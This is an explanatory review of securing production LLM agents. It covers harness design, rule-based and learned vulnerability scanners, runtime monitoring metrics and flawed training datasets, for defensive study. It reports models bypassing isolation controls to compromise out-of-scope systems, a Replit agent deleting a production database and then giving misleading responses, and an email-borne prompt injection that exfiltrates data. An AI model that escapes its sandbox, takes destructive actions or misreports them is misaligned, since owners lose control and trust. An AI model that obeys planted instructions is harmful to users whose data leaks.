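# Learned vulnerability detection and runtime monitoring for production LLM agents

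## What has to be secured in a production agent

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, works on a task by repeatedly calling software tools. Companies run agents in production, with live data and real users, to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. The software around the model can contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code or configuration that let someone do what the system's owner did not permit. An agent can also do something harmful when all of its code works as written.

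Learned vulnerability detection uses trained models to find vulnerabilities in code. In runtime monitoring, a component examines an agent's behaviour while it runs and can log an action, raise an alert, ask a person or block the action. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, March 2026) presents a scanner that searches agent software for vulnerabilities using rules written by people. Its closing sentence lists "learning-based vulnerability detection and inference-time monitoring" as future work towards continuous security auditing of production agents (inference is the running of a trained model), but the paper sketches neither method. The pairing still makes sense, because people must write each of the scanner's rules in advance, and reading the code cannot show how a model will respond to future input, such as a new email.

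### The parts of an agent

A bare language model takes one prompt and returns one response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently. It describes the core of an agent as a cycle in which the system observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before the next step.

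The ordinary software that runs that cycle is usually called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment, excluding the model's weights and the systems the agent acts on. The paper divides the harness into eight components. Planning, context and memory, tool interfaces and standing instructions determine what the agent is able to do. The sandbox (the technical boundary around files, network and processes) and the permission model (which actions run automatically, which need approval, which are forbidden) determine what it is allowed to do. The rest are checks and logs, and the machinery for retries and timeouts.

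*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reduces the same arrangement to two functions. At step *t* the harness builds the context *c* from the interaction history *τ* and the stored material *ρ* (memory, installed skills, plugins, tool descriptions). The model *M* produces an output *y*, and the harness turns that output into an action *a*:

*cₜ* = φ(*τₜ*, *ρ*),  *yₜ* ~ *M*(· | *cₜ*),  *aₜ* = ψ(*yₜ*, *τₜ*, *ρ*)

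The tilde means that the output is sampled at random, so the same context can yield different outputs. The model reads only what φ supplies and affects the world only through ψ. An attacker therefore has to get something through both functions to have a real effect, and a defender can inspect the context, the output or the action.

The harness appears to matter a great deal for safety, though its effect is hard to measure. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised OpenAI's own and third parties' systems. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's later preliminary finding that the measured propensity to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure can be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. OpenAI reported this figure itself, for one evaluation, and it does not carry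 over to other systems.

Memory includes the current conversation and anything the harness stores for later sessions, such as notes or a database of earlier findings. Tools are functions that the harness can run for the model. Agents reach many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes three participants in MCP. The host is the application that the user sees, the server provides tools and data, and a client inside the host connects to the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each request in the July 2026 version is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and capabilities.

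The MCP settings file matters for security because whoever edits it can decide how much of the disk the agent can reach. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Connect local servers*, a few lines of configuration make the host start a filesystem server with access to specific directories. The harness's own sandbox may not limit that access. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

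### One request, from text to effect

A hypothetical company lets its customers ask about their bills in a chat window. An invoice agent runs the chat, with tools that read the billing mailbox, fetch web pages, query the customer database and send messages. A customer logs in, writes that she paid twice for September, and asks for a corrected invoice by email.

The harness first builds a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. In Codex, according to Bolin, every item in the prompt also has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call (a request that the harness run a function). Here it returns a tool call to query the database for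 the customer's number.

So far the model has only produced text. The harness parses that text, checks whether its permission rules allow the call, runs the query, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. In its next outputs, the model requests a search of the mailbox for the customer's letters and a page from the payment provider that shows the two transactions. It then requests to send an email with the corrected invoice attached. When the harness carries out this last request, the email leaves the company and cannot be recalled. Finally the model produces an answer for the chat window, and the turn ends. This turn took four tool calls; Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in one. The trace of the run is the ordered record of all these inputs, outputs, calls and effects.

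By the time of the email, the prompt contains words from the company, the customer, the database, everyone whose mail the search returned and the owner of a web page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that harnesses typically put tool results back into the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. An attacker can type such text directly into the chat or plant it indirectly, in an email or a page that the agent will read later. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot, in which an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it compiles earlier emails and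 attachments and sends them out of the organisation. The employee doesn't click on anything, and the assistant uses the employee's own permissions throughout.

A standing instruction such as "never send records to strangers" reduces the risk by an unknown amount. Gertler and colleagues stress that such guidance is part of the model's context, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

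### Four problems in the invoice agent

Suppose that the invoice agent has the following problems.

1. A tool passes model output to a shell, the program that runs operating-system commands. To download a page, the page-fetching tool pastes the address from the model into a command line. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so an "address" that contains a semicolon and a second command makes the shell run both. Programmers call this command injection.
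2. The database tool does not check that a record belongs to the requesting user. It accepts any customer number in the model's request and returns the record. A customer who asks about somebody else's number gets somebody else's bills.
3. An MCP setting grants access to the whole disk. An engineer wanted to share one folder of invoice templates and entered the root directory instead.
4. The agent reads a customer record and then sends it to an outside address. A mail in the billing mailbox, which anybody can write to, asked for a copy "for the auditors". The code has no flaw: the database tool returned a record that the requesting customer was entitled to see, and the message tool delivered a message.

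A security engineer who had never seen an agent would recognize the flaws in the shell command, the database tool and the MCP setting. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such flaws ordinary software faults and matches some of them to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types. A parser that evaluates an argument from the model, for instance, may correspond to CWE-94, code injection. The paper argues that the difference is the authority an agent has when a bug occurs. An agent that runs on a user's own machine has access to the shell, the files and the stored passwords, and each stage of its software runs with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any one stage. This argument is weaker for a server-side agent, like the invoice agent, if the company gives it an account with fewer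 privileges. Such flaws are common. For their benchmark, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 446 published advisories about the source code of a single agent, OpenClaw.

An agent can be unsafe even when each of its components is sound. For example, a model's refusal has no effect if the parser strips it out, and vetting a skill does not help if the loader runs the skill's setup code before the permission check.

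A good sandbox would contain only some of the four problems. Gertler and colleagues separate sandbox failures from permission failures because a correctly isolated process can still do something unauthorised inside its workspace, and no approval policy can contain a process that has escaped. Confining the filesystem server to one folder would fix the MCP setting. But even a perfect sandbox would not stop the agent from leaking a record by email, because the agent needs both the database and the mail server to do its job.

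### What a team can find before release

A reviewer can find the shell command, the missing check and the root directory before any customer logs in, because all three are visible in files that stay the same on every run. The reviewer only has to see that untrusted data could reach a dangerous operation, or that a check or limit is missing, and can do so without knowing which emails will arrive.

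The fourth problem arises from a particular email, a particular record and an output that the model might not produce again, so it isn't contained in any file. Developers of code scanners recognise this limit. Zhang and colleagues' OpenClaw study excludes failures that arise only at runtime or depend on the model's semantic judgement, and Agent Audit's developers state that it does not execute or simulate prompt-injection payloads. Sotiropoulos describes how an agent can use legitimate tools, with the right permissions, in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". Such failures can also happen without an attacker. In his account of an incident at the coding platform Replit, an agent hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses about it.

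The fourth problem could also be seen as a design flaw, because the company let the agent write to arbitrary addresses. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped this leak, and teams that can work with such a list should have one. But customers change their addresses and ask for copies to go to their accountants. Once the company permits any of that, whether a message is harmful depends on whose record it contains and who asked for it, and those facts exist only during the run. Testers can also plant hostile mails before release, but this only shows how the agent responds to the mails they thought of.

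A vulnerability can also first appear after release, because code and configuration keep changing. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. In a rug-pull attack, a tool changes after a team has vetted it but keeps the trust the team granted.

### The OWASP list

Many scanners and monitors describe their findings in the vocabulary of OWASP, an open security community long known for its list of the main risks in web applications. On 10 December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name the ten entries, and Sotiropoulos explains them in his slides roughly as follows:

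- ASI01, agent goal hijack: planted text turns the agent towards somebody else's aim
- ASI02, tool misuse: the agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: credentials or roles pass to an agent that should not hold them
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, model or server from a third party brings malicious behaviour with it
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task
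- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: false material in the agent's memory steers its later work
- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures: one fault spreads through a chain of connected agents
- ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation: a person approves something harmful because the agent's explanation sounded authoritative
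- ASI10, rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended task

The invoice agent's shell command fits ASI05. The missing ownership check and the over-broad disk access are closest to ASI03, which covers agents with too much authority. The leaked record falls under ASI02 in any case, and also under ASI01 if a planted email caused it. The list sorts risks by what goes wrong, so one entry can cover both a coding mistake and harmful behaviour by sound code. A team therefore cannot tell from an entry's number whether to look for the problem in a repository or in a trace.

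The ranking rests mainly on expert judgement. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name a real incident for six of the ten entries. OWASP has since relied more on incident data for its separate list for LLM applications. For the edition announced in September (OWASP, 2026), contributors tested the community's ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe, came third.

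### Counting hits and false alarms

Scanners and monitors both sort cases into flagged and unflagged, and the same few ratios describe how well they do it. Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 of the invoice agent's tool calls, of which 20 are harmful. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

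Suppose a detector flags 16 of 20 real vulnerabilities or harmful actions and 49 of 980 harmless cases. Its recall, the share of real vulnerabilities or harmful actions that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. Its false discovery rate is one minus precision, or about 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5%.

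People often confuse the last two. In the table, the false-positive rate is only 5%, yet three out of four alerts are false. If the same 20 harmful calls were spread among 10,000, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise about 499 false alarms along with its 16 hits, and precision would drop to 3%. Precision depends on how rare the harm is as well as on the detector, so precision measured on a benchmark full of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to precision in a production system where harm is rare.

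Some evaluations can fill in only part of the table. On its own benchmark, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Zhang and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and probably could not, because a program has no natural number of harmless places to count.

The choice of case also matters for monitors. In the fourth problem, the database query is harmless by itself, and a message to an outside address usually is too, but together they cause a leak. A team that scores its monitor call by call may have no entry for that leak, whereas a team that scores whole runs would record one harmful run, and one miss if the monitor raised no alert.

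## Scanning agent code with written rules

Rule-based analysis searches code, without running it, for patterns or data flows that people have defined as dangerous in written rules. Developers have long checked web applications this way, which they call static application security testing, and three of their tools recur in the research on agents. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how they differ. Bandit, a scanner for Python, parses a program into a tree and runs security checks over it. Semgrep, which covers many languages, applies rules that look much like the code they match. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, loads the code into a relational database and runs queries on it, including some that trace how data travels from one function to another.

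### Matching patterns

The invoice agent's page-fetching tool, which passes model output to a shell, might look like this in Python:

```python
@tool
def fetch_page(url):
    command = "curl -s " + url
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True)
```

The line `@tool` registers the function so that the model can call it, and `shell=True` passes the finished command to a shell. Scanners parse the code into an abstract syntax tree because a text search for `shell=True` would report comments that mention the phrase and miss the same option with spaces around the equals sign. Every call, argument and assignment is a node in the tree. The last line of the tool becomes a call node with branches for the function name, the argument `command` and the option `shell`. A rule describes part of such a tree. For example, a rule can match any call to `subprocess.run` in which `shell`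 is true and the command is not a fixed string, which includes the call in the tool above however the line is formatted.

A rule that matches only a particular call is quick to write and run, but it ignores how the call's input is handled. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three agent tools that contain the same command-execution call. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second overwrites the input with a constant before the call, so nobody outside can influence it. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values. A scanner that looks only for the call reports all three.

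### Following the data

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation without being made safe first. It starts from sources, the places where untrusted data enters the program. In `fetch_page` the source is the parameter `url`, because the model fills it in and an email may have influenced the model. The analyser labels `url` as tainted, then applies the same label to values built from it. The next line joins `url` to a fixed string, so `command` is tainted too. If the programmer had assigned a constant to `command` instead, it would not be tainted, which is why taint analysis does not flag Cui's overwritten input.

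Propagation gets harder when the data passes through a library, because the analyser needs a description of which inputs of each library function can affect its output. If a description omits a real flow, the analyser misses every vulnerability that depends on that flow. People usually write these descriptions by hand, which Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, call tedious and potentially unsound. They had an LLM agent write 97 descriptions for six large Go codebases and checked them with a symbolic algorithm, which proved the descriptions sound for 93% of the methods they cover.

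Along the way, the analyser looks for sanitizers, which are operations that make data safe. For example, Python's `shlex.quote()` wraps the address in quotation marks so that the shell reads a semicolon as an ordinary character. The trace ends at a sink, an operation dangerous with untrusted input, such as `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`. If a tainted value reaches the sink without passing through a sanitizer, the analyser reports the path.

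A sanitizer protects only particular sinks. Quoting the address stops it from starting a second command, but the address can still point to an internal administration page that the company never meant the agent to fetch. That flaw is server-side request forgery (CWE-918), and the analyser needs a different sanitizer for it, such as a check against permitted hosts.

### New sources and sinks

Scanning agent code uses these same techniques with a different list of sources and sinks. Conventional rule sets trace data from web requests to databases, shells and redirects. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) treats the model as a new source of untrusted input to existing sinks. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who audited OpenClaw, propose a longer list. Their sources include retrieved documents, tool results, tool-call arguments, old memory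 entries and skill descriptions. Their sinks include shells, prompt templates, memory writers, tool dispatchers and log writers.

A prompt template is a sink because text inserted into the system prompt gains the authority of the company's own instructions. Memory is both a source and a sink, because an attacker's sentence can be written to it in one session and read from it weeks later. An analyser that follows data only within one request misses that connection. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies the same terms to whole tools. A source tool may return attacker-controlled content (searching the web, reading email), and a sink tool may have a security-relevant effect (sending email, executing code). By these definitions, the invoice agent's mailbox search is a source and its message tool is a sink.

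Taint analysis traces untrusted input through code to dangerous operations, but it cannot trace that input through a model call because, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, no code describes what happens inside one. Some analysers treat the call as opaque, which cuts off every flow through it. Others taint the whole output, so a single untrusted email in the prompt makes everything the agent does afterwards look suspicious. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) splits the problem into whether a piece of the prompt can carry over into the model's output, and whether the surrounding code passes that output to a dangerous operation. For example, if the model is asked whether an email is an invoice and the harness accepts only yes or no, a shell command in the email cannot carry over. Most prompts restrict the output less, so an analyser will sometimes be wrong when it concludes that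 an input cannot carry over.

General-purpose tools have begun to include agent-specific rules. In July 2026, GitHub announced a JavaScript and TypeScript query for system prompt injection in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026). According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the query reports untrusted user input that flows into a model's system prompt.

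### Agent Audit

Agent Audit runs four scanners side by side and combines their findings under 57 rules. Its Python scanner does taint analysis and recognises twelve ways of registering a tool. A credential scanner searches for passwords and keys with more than 40 text patterns, then discards strings that are too regular to be real secrets. A configuration scanner reads nine MCP settings formats as structured data. One of its rules reports overly broad filesystem access, so it should catch the root directory in the invoice agent's settings. The last scanner looks for excessive privileges, such as a program's ability to act as administrator without a password.

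Every finding gets a confidence score. Zhang, Nian and Zhao start at 0.90 for code inside a tool and 0.55 for code elsewhere, because tools handle text from the model. Findings that score at least 0.92 go in the "block" tier, those from 0.60 up to 0.92 in "warn" and those from 0.30 up to 0.60 in "info". The scanner suppresses the rest. Before any other adjustment, `fetch_page` would score 0.90 and produce a warning. If it had a sanitizer, the scanner would multiply that score by 0.20, giving 0.18, and suppress the finding.

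That is the right outcome for `shlex.quote()`, but the list of sanitizers also includes `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. Malicious and harmless addresses are both strings, so on these numbers, a developer who adds a type check to `fetch_page` removes the warning without fixing the vulnerability. The scanner's developers say they set the thresholds by trial rather than deriving them from a formal model.

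The taint analysis also stops at function boundaries. If `fetch_page` passed the address to a helper function that ran the command, the scanner would find a source but no sink in `fetch_page`. It might still report the helper, because it treats function parameters as sources, but the finding would start from 0.55 and probably end up in "info", even though the vulnerability is the same. CodeQL can follow data across functions, which is one reason to run it as well. Agent Audit is also mainly a Python tool, and only searches JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns.

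Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities in Agent-Vuln-Bench, with 6 false positives. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark from 22 code samples, some of which reproduce published vulnerabilities. Semgrep found 10 vulnerabilities and Bandit found 11, both without a false positive. Agent Audit's developers give Bandit's recall as 29.7%, but they calculated it from only 37 cases (11 found and 26 missed). Over all 42, it would be 26.2%.

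The gap to Semgrep is real, but its size depends on which vulnerabilities the developers put in the benchmark. Ten of the 42 are in MCP settings, where Semgrep found none, and twelve are exposed credentials, where it found one. If those groups do not overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the remaining 20, or 45%, against 24% overall. The same people wrote the rules and chose the test cases, so the 95% recall mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Agent Audit's results on other people's software are weaker. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLens* that it found no vulnerability they could validate in Langflow, a widely used agent application.

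### Rules for tool servers and runaway loops

Two narrower scanners look for problems that general rule sets have no category for. mcp-sec-audit, presented in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), searches an MCP server's Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns. It reports capabilities, such as writing files or running commands, and suggests restrictions to match. The ability to run commands is not in itself a vulnerability, because that may be the server's purpose, but someone about to install a weather tool would want to know that it can run them.

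Huang and her co-authors tested the scanner on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, and it flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%). It rated 92.3% of them as low risk and the rest as medium. The paper suggests that a team could make its build fail when the risk is critical, but that rule would have let every one of these samples through. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it cannot yet analyze. A second mode, which runs the server in a sandbox and feeds it hostile input, flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7, even though their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages, so the score does little to identify which flaw a server has.

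The other scanner looks for agents that fail to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit. One of its cases is an assistant that Nvidia published as a template. The assistant calls the model in a loop that only the model's output can end. When the reply is empty or malformed, it adds a request for a real answer to the conversation and calls the model again, so each round makes the prompt longer and costs money.

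A search for `while True` can miss such loops, because in many agent frameworks the programmer declares that step A leads to step B and step B back to A, and the framework does the looping. The scanner, IAL-Scan, first translates the code of eight frameworks into common terms (model call, tool call, stored state, limit) and builds a graph of what can lead to what. It then looks for cycles that an agent can enter and that contain something costly or something that grows, and checks whether a limit covers each one. A cap on an inner agent's turns does not count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

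Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent repositories. The rules produced 340 candidates, a language model cut these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68, for a precision of 91.9%. The rules alone would have had a precision of 20% (68 of 340). Recall is harder to judge because the researchers found seven missed loops by checking what two other methods had flagged, so any loop that all three methods missed is not counted.

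### ClawAudit and the value of specialised rules

Semgrep may have performed poorly on Agent-Vuln-Bench because its engine is unsuited to agents, or only because nobody had written the right rules for it. ClawAudit, an auditing framework by Zhang, Li and colleagues, helps distinguish between these explanations because it adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL without changing either engine.

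The researchers used the 446 OpenClaw advisories in their benchmark, OpenClawBench. They wrote the rules from the 229 published before 1 April 2026. After finishing the rules, they collected the other 217 and tested the rules on them once.

| Configuration | Found before 1 April (of 229) | Found from 1 April (of 217) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit's rules | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
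| CodeQL, extended security suite | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit's queries | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

Adding 47 rules to Semgrep Pro's roughly 2,815 general ones let it find vulnerabilities it had missed. The biggest gain was in symlink following, where a program opens a link that leads outside the folder it should stay in. Semgrep Pro found none of 15 such advisories on its own and 13 with the added rules.

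Many of the rules flag a dangerous operation that lacks its usual safety check. One CodeQL query reports any call that joins file paths if an argument has a name like `filename` or `userpath` and the surrounding function never calls a containment check such as `realpath`. This is pattern matching over a whole function, and it uses the argument's name as a proxy for whether an attacker controls the value. Full taint analysis would not need that proxy, but it was too slow here. On OpenClaw's whole codebase of 16,433 files, 21 of CodeQL's 104 stock queries, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours each. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that these queries fail on other projects.

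The split by date is good evidence that the rules find new flaws in OpenClaw, but it gives no evidence about other agents because both halves of the data come from that project. The comparison uses stock CodeQL from December 2025, which lacks the newer prompt-injection query, but that query covers only one of the study's five categories of flaw.

A more serious concern is that the researchers counted an advisory as found if the scanner reported anything in a file that the later fix changed. They chose this because fixes often move code around, which makes matching by line unreliable. But they scanned only the files that each fix changed, so any finding outside the test files counted, whether or not it concerned the vulnerability. This favors broad rules, and holding back the later advisories does not correct for it. Scanning so few files may also have put the stock CodeQL queries at a disadvantage,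 because they cannot trace a taint path that starts in a file the fix left unchanged. The ranking of the four configurations is probably right, but the recall figures for the added rules are best read as upper estimates.

### The cost of false alarms

The researchers then scanned OpenClaw as it stood in June 2026. With the added rules, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings in production code and CodeQL produced 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged 3 from each to be correct, for a combined precision of 12% (6 of 50).

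The paper doesn't report how long a check takes. If each takes ten minutes, which is fast for code the reviewer didn't write, checking the 3,473 Semgrep findings would take about 579 hours, or 72 eight-hour working days. At 12% precision, about 417 findings would be correct and 3,056 would be wrong, so the reviewer would spend about 83 minutes per correct finding (10 / 0.12). Halving the time per check would halve that figure, and so would doubling the precision, which is why so much later work tries to filter findings.

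These totals are rough. With 3 correct out of 25, a standard 95% interval for the precision runs from about 3% to 31%. That interval assumes a simple random sample, but the researchers stratified by rule, which gives rules with few findings more weight than they have in the full set. None of the sampled findings from the rules with the most findings were correct, so the precision over all 3,473 could well be below 12%. A single reviewer judged the sample and counted a finding as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not anybody could exploit it.

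Rules can match far more code than is exploitable. In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Cui's analyser listed 23,866 security-sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories and found evidence that outside data could influence 41% of them. Of the 22 behaviours Cui reproduced by running code, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and existing guards covered the other 20.

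All six correct findings in the OpenClaw sample came from narrow rules, such as one that reports a sandbox switched off by default. A team with little time should start with the narrow rules but should not expect 67% or 75% recall from them. Those figures are for the full set, including the broad rules, and the study does not report recall for the narrow rules alone.

### Flaws without a code shape

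The invoice agent's database tool, with its missing ownership check, shows why more rules will not close the rest of the gap:

```python
@tool
def get_bills(customer_number):
    query = "SELECT * FROM bills WHERE customer = ?"
    return cursor.execute(query, (customer_number,)).fetchall()
```

Taint analysis correctly reports nothing for this function. The customer number is a source and the database call is a sink, but the question mark in the query makes the database treat the number as a value, which is the standard protection against SQL injection. The function also omits an ownership check, but the same code would be correct in a tool for the company's accountants, who may see every bill. The scanner can't determine whether the omission is a mistake because the function doesn't specify who may see which bills.

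Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same difficulty in three classes of OpenClaw advisory. For flaws of resource ownership like this one (CWE-639), the added rules found 5 of 10 with Semgrep and 6 of 10 with CodeQL. An incomplete denylist (CWE-184) omits something it should forbid, as when a shell tool blocks `curl` but not `wget`. Such a list looks like any other list, and the rules found 6 of 16 with Semgrep and 8 of 16 with CodeQL. Information exposure (CWE-200) depends on which strings are secret and can happen in a log, an error message or a web address, each of which needs its own rule. Semgrep found 4 of 10 and CodeQL found 8, but findings were matched by file, so some of CodeQL's may have concerned something else in the same file.

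Pattern-based rules can detect some missing authorization checks, although *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* states that they cannot. When a project has a named function for the check, a rule can report every handler that fails to call it, though it will accept a call that checks the wrong thing. For one class of missing authorization (CWE-285), ClawAudit's CodeQL queries found 15 of 18 advisories, on the same lenient count.

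Teams can also change the code so that a scanner can check the policy. If the harness took the customer number from the login session, the model would have no reason to supply one, and the team could declare the customer field of every query a sink for model output. Ordinary taint analysis would then flag any new tool written like `get_bills`. Somebody still has to state the policies, and a large codebase needs many of them. Besides ranking findings by data from real runs, Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest inferring such policies from a project's existing permission checks and testing every handler against them. They have not built this, and it could only help a project that already checks ownership in some places. If none of the invoice agent's tools compares the customer number with the login, the code contains no policy to infer.

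## Training a classifier to recognise vulnerable code

People write the rules in Semgrep and ClawAudit by hand. A trained classifier instead learns patterns that separate vulnerable functions from safe ones, using examples that people have already labelled. This could save a lot of work and might catch flaws that no rule describes. However, it is hard to tell whether the classifier has learned to recognise vulnerabilities or only something that tends to accompany them in the training data.

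### From security fixes to a probability

The examples usually come from the history of open-source projects. Dataset builders find commits that fixed a vulnerability, then label the old versions of the changed functions vulnerable and the new versions safe. Suppose the invoice agent's developers repair `fetch_page` by passing the address to `curl` without a shell. The version with `shell=True` becomes a vulnerable example and the repaired version a safe one. Many datasets also include functions that no security fix changed, labelled safe.

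A neural network works on numbers, so the builders have to convert the code. They can split it into tokens (`subprocess`, `run`, `shell` and so on) and represent each token by a list of numbers. Or they can build a graph whose edges show, for example, which statement can run after which, or where a variable got its value. In either case the network condenses the function into a single list of numbers *h*, and its last layer turns *h* into a probability *p* that the function is vulnerable:

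*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *w* and *b* are weights set by training. With a label *y* of 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe, the training program adjusts all the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is small when vulnerable functions get probabilities near 1 and safe ones get probabilities near 0. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every function whose probability is at least that high. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cannot reduce recall and may raise it, but it usually adds false alarms.

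A classifier learns to recognise vulnerable code from examples, so nobody has to write down the pattern, but the pattern is spread over millions of weights that a reviewer can't read. Anyone who reads Agent Audit's list of sanitizers can see that `isinstance()` doesn't belong there and delete it. If a classifier had learned the same mistake, a reviewer could discover it only by testing, and would probably need new examples and more training to correct it.

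### Early detectors and re-tests

VulDeePecker, an early deep-learning detector from 2018, used a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order. Devign (2019), which shares its name with its developers' dataset, used a network that works on program graphs. LineVul (2022) used a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. Researchers mostly compared such detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reports that the best published F1 on BigVul, a popular dataset of C and C++ functions, was 96.46%.

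Other researchers soon doubted these scores. Chakraborty and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on code from real projects, and that classifiers relied on regularities in their datasets. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme found that models that classified functions with up to 70% accuracy could not tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

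PrimeVul, a dataset built from real repositories, tests whether a detector can tell vulnerable code from its fixed version. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) collects the published results. Seven-billion-parameter models trained for PrimeVul had an F1 of 18% to 21% but got only 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs right, and they cleared both versions in 84% to 88% of pairs. On another set of pairs, LineVul had an F1 of 64% but got 2% of pairs right.

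F1 can be this misleading because a detector can earn it without distinguishing anything. Imagine a detector that flags each function at random with probability *r*. If half the functions are vulnerable, its recall is *r* and its precision is one half, so

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + 2*r*)

which reaches 67% when it flags everything. On pairs, the random detector gives the correct answer with probability *r*(1 − *r*), and the exact reverse of the correct answer just as often. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. Their net score is zero for any random detector, however often it flags.

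In *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all*, Norton (2026) tested seven models on twelve datasets and described practical tools as still unreliable.

### Wrong labels, duplicates and shortcuts

Many functions in the training data have the wrong label. Risse, Liu and Böhme drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the fixes. They concluded that only 47 of the functions from Devign, 39 from BigVul and 65 from DiverseVul were vulnerable. Many of the errors come from assuming that every function changed by a fix was at fault. For instance, a developer may fix a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter, and then every function that passes this parameter has to change. Devign's security fixes were also identified by searching commit messages for keywords, which explains 27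 of the 50 wrong labels in the Devign sample. The two researchers at first agreed on only 82% of functions, so the exact counts are uncertain, but that much disagreement cannot account for error rates of 35% to 61%.

Duplicates also inflate scores. Risse and colleagues partly repeated an earlier label check by Croft and colleagues, who found many duplicated functions, some with contradictory labels. If a function is in both the training and test sets, a classifier can get it right by reproducing a memorised label. Splitting the functions at random does not prevent this, because projects copy code from one another. It is safer to remove near-copies and then split by project and date.

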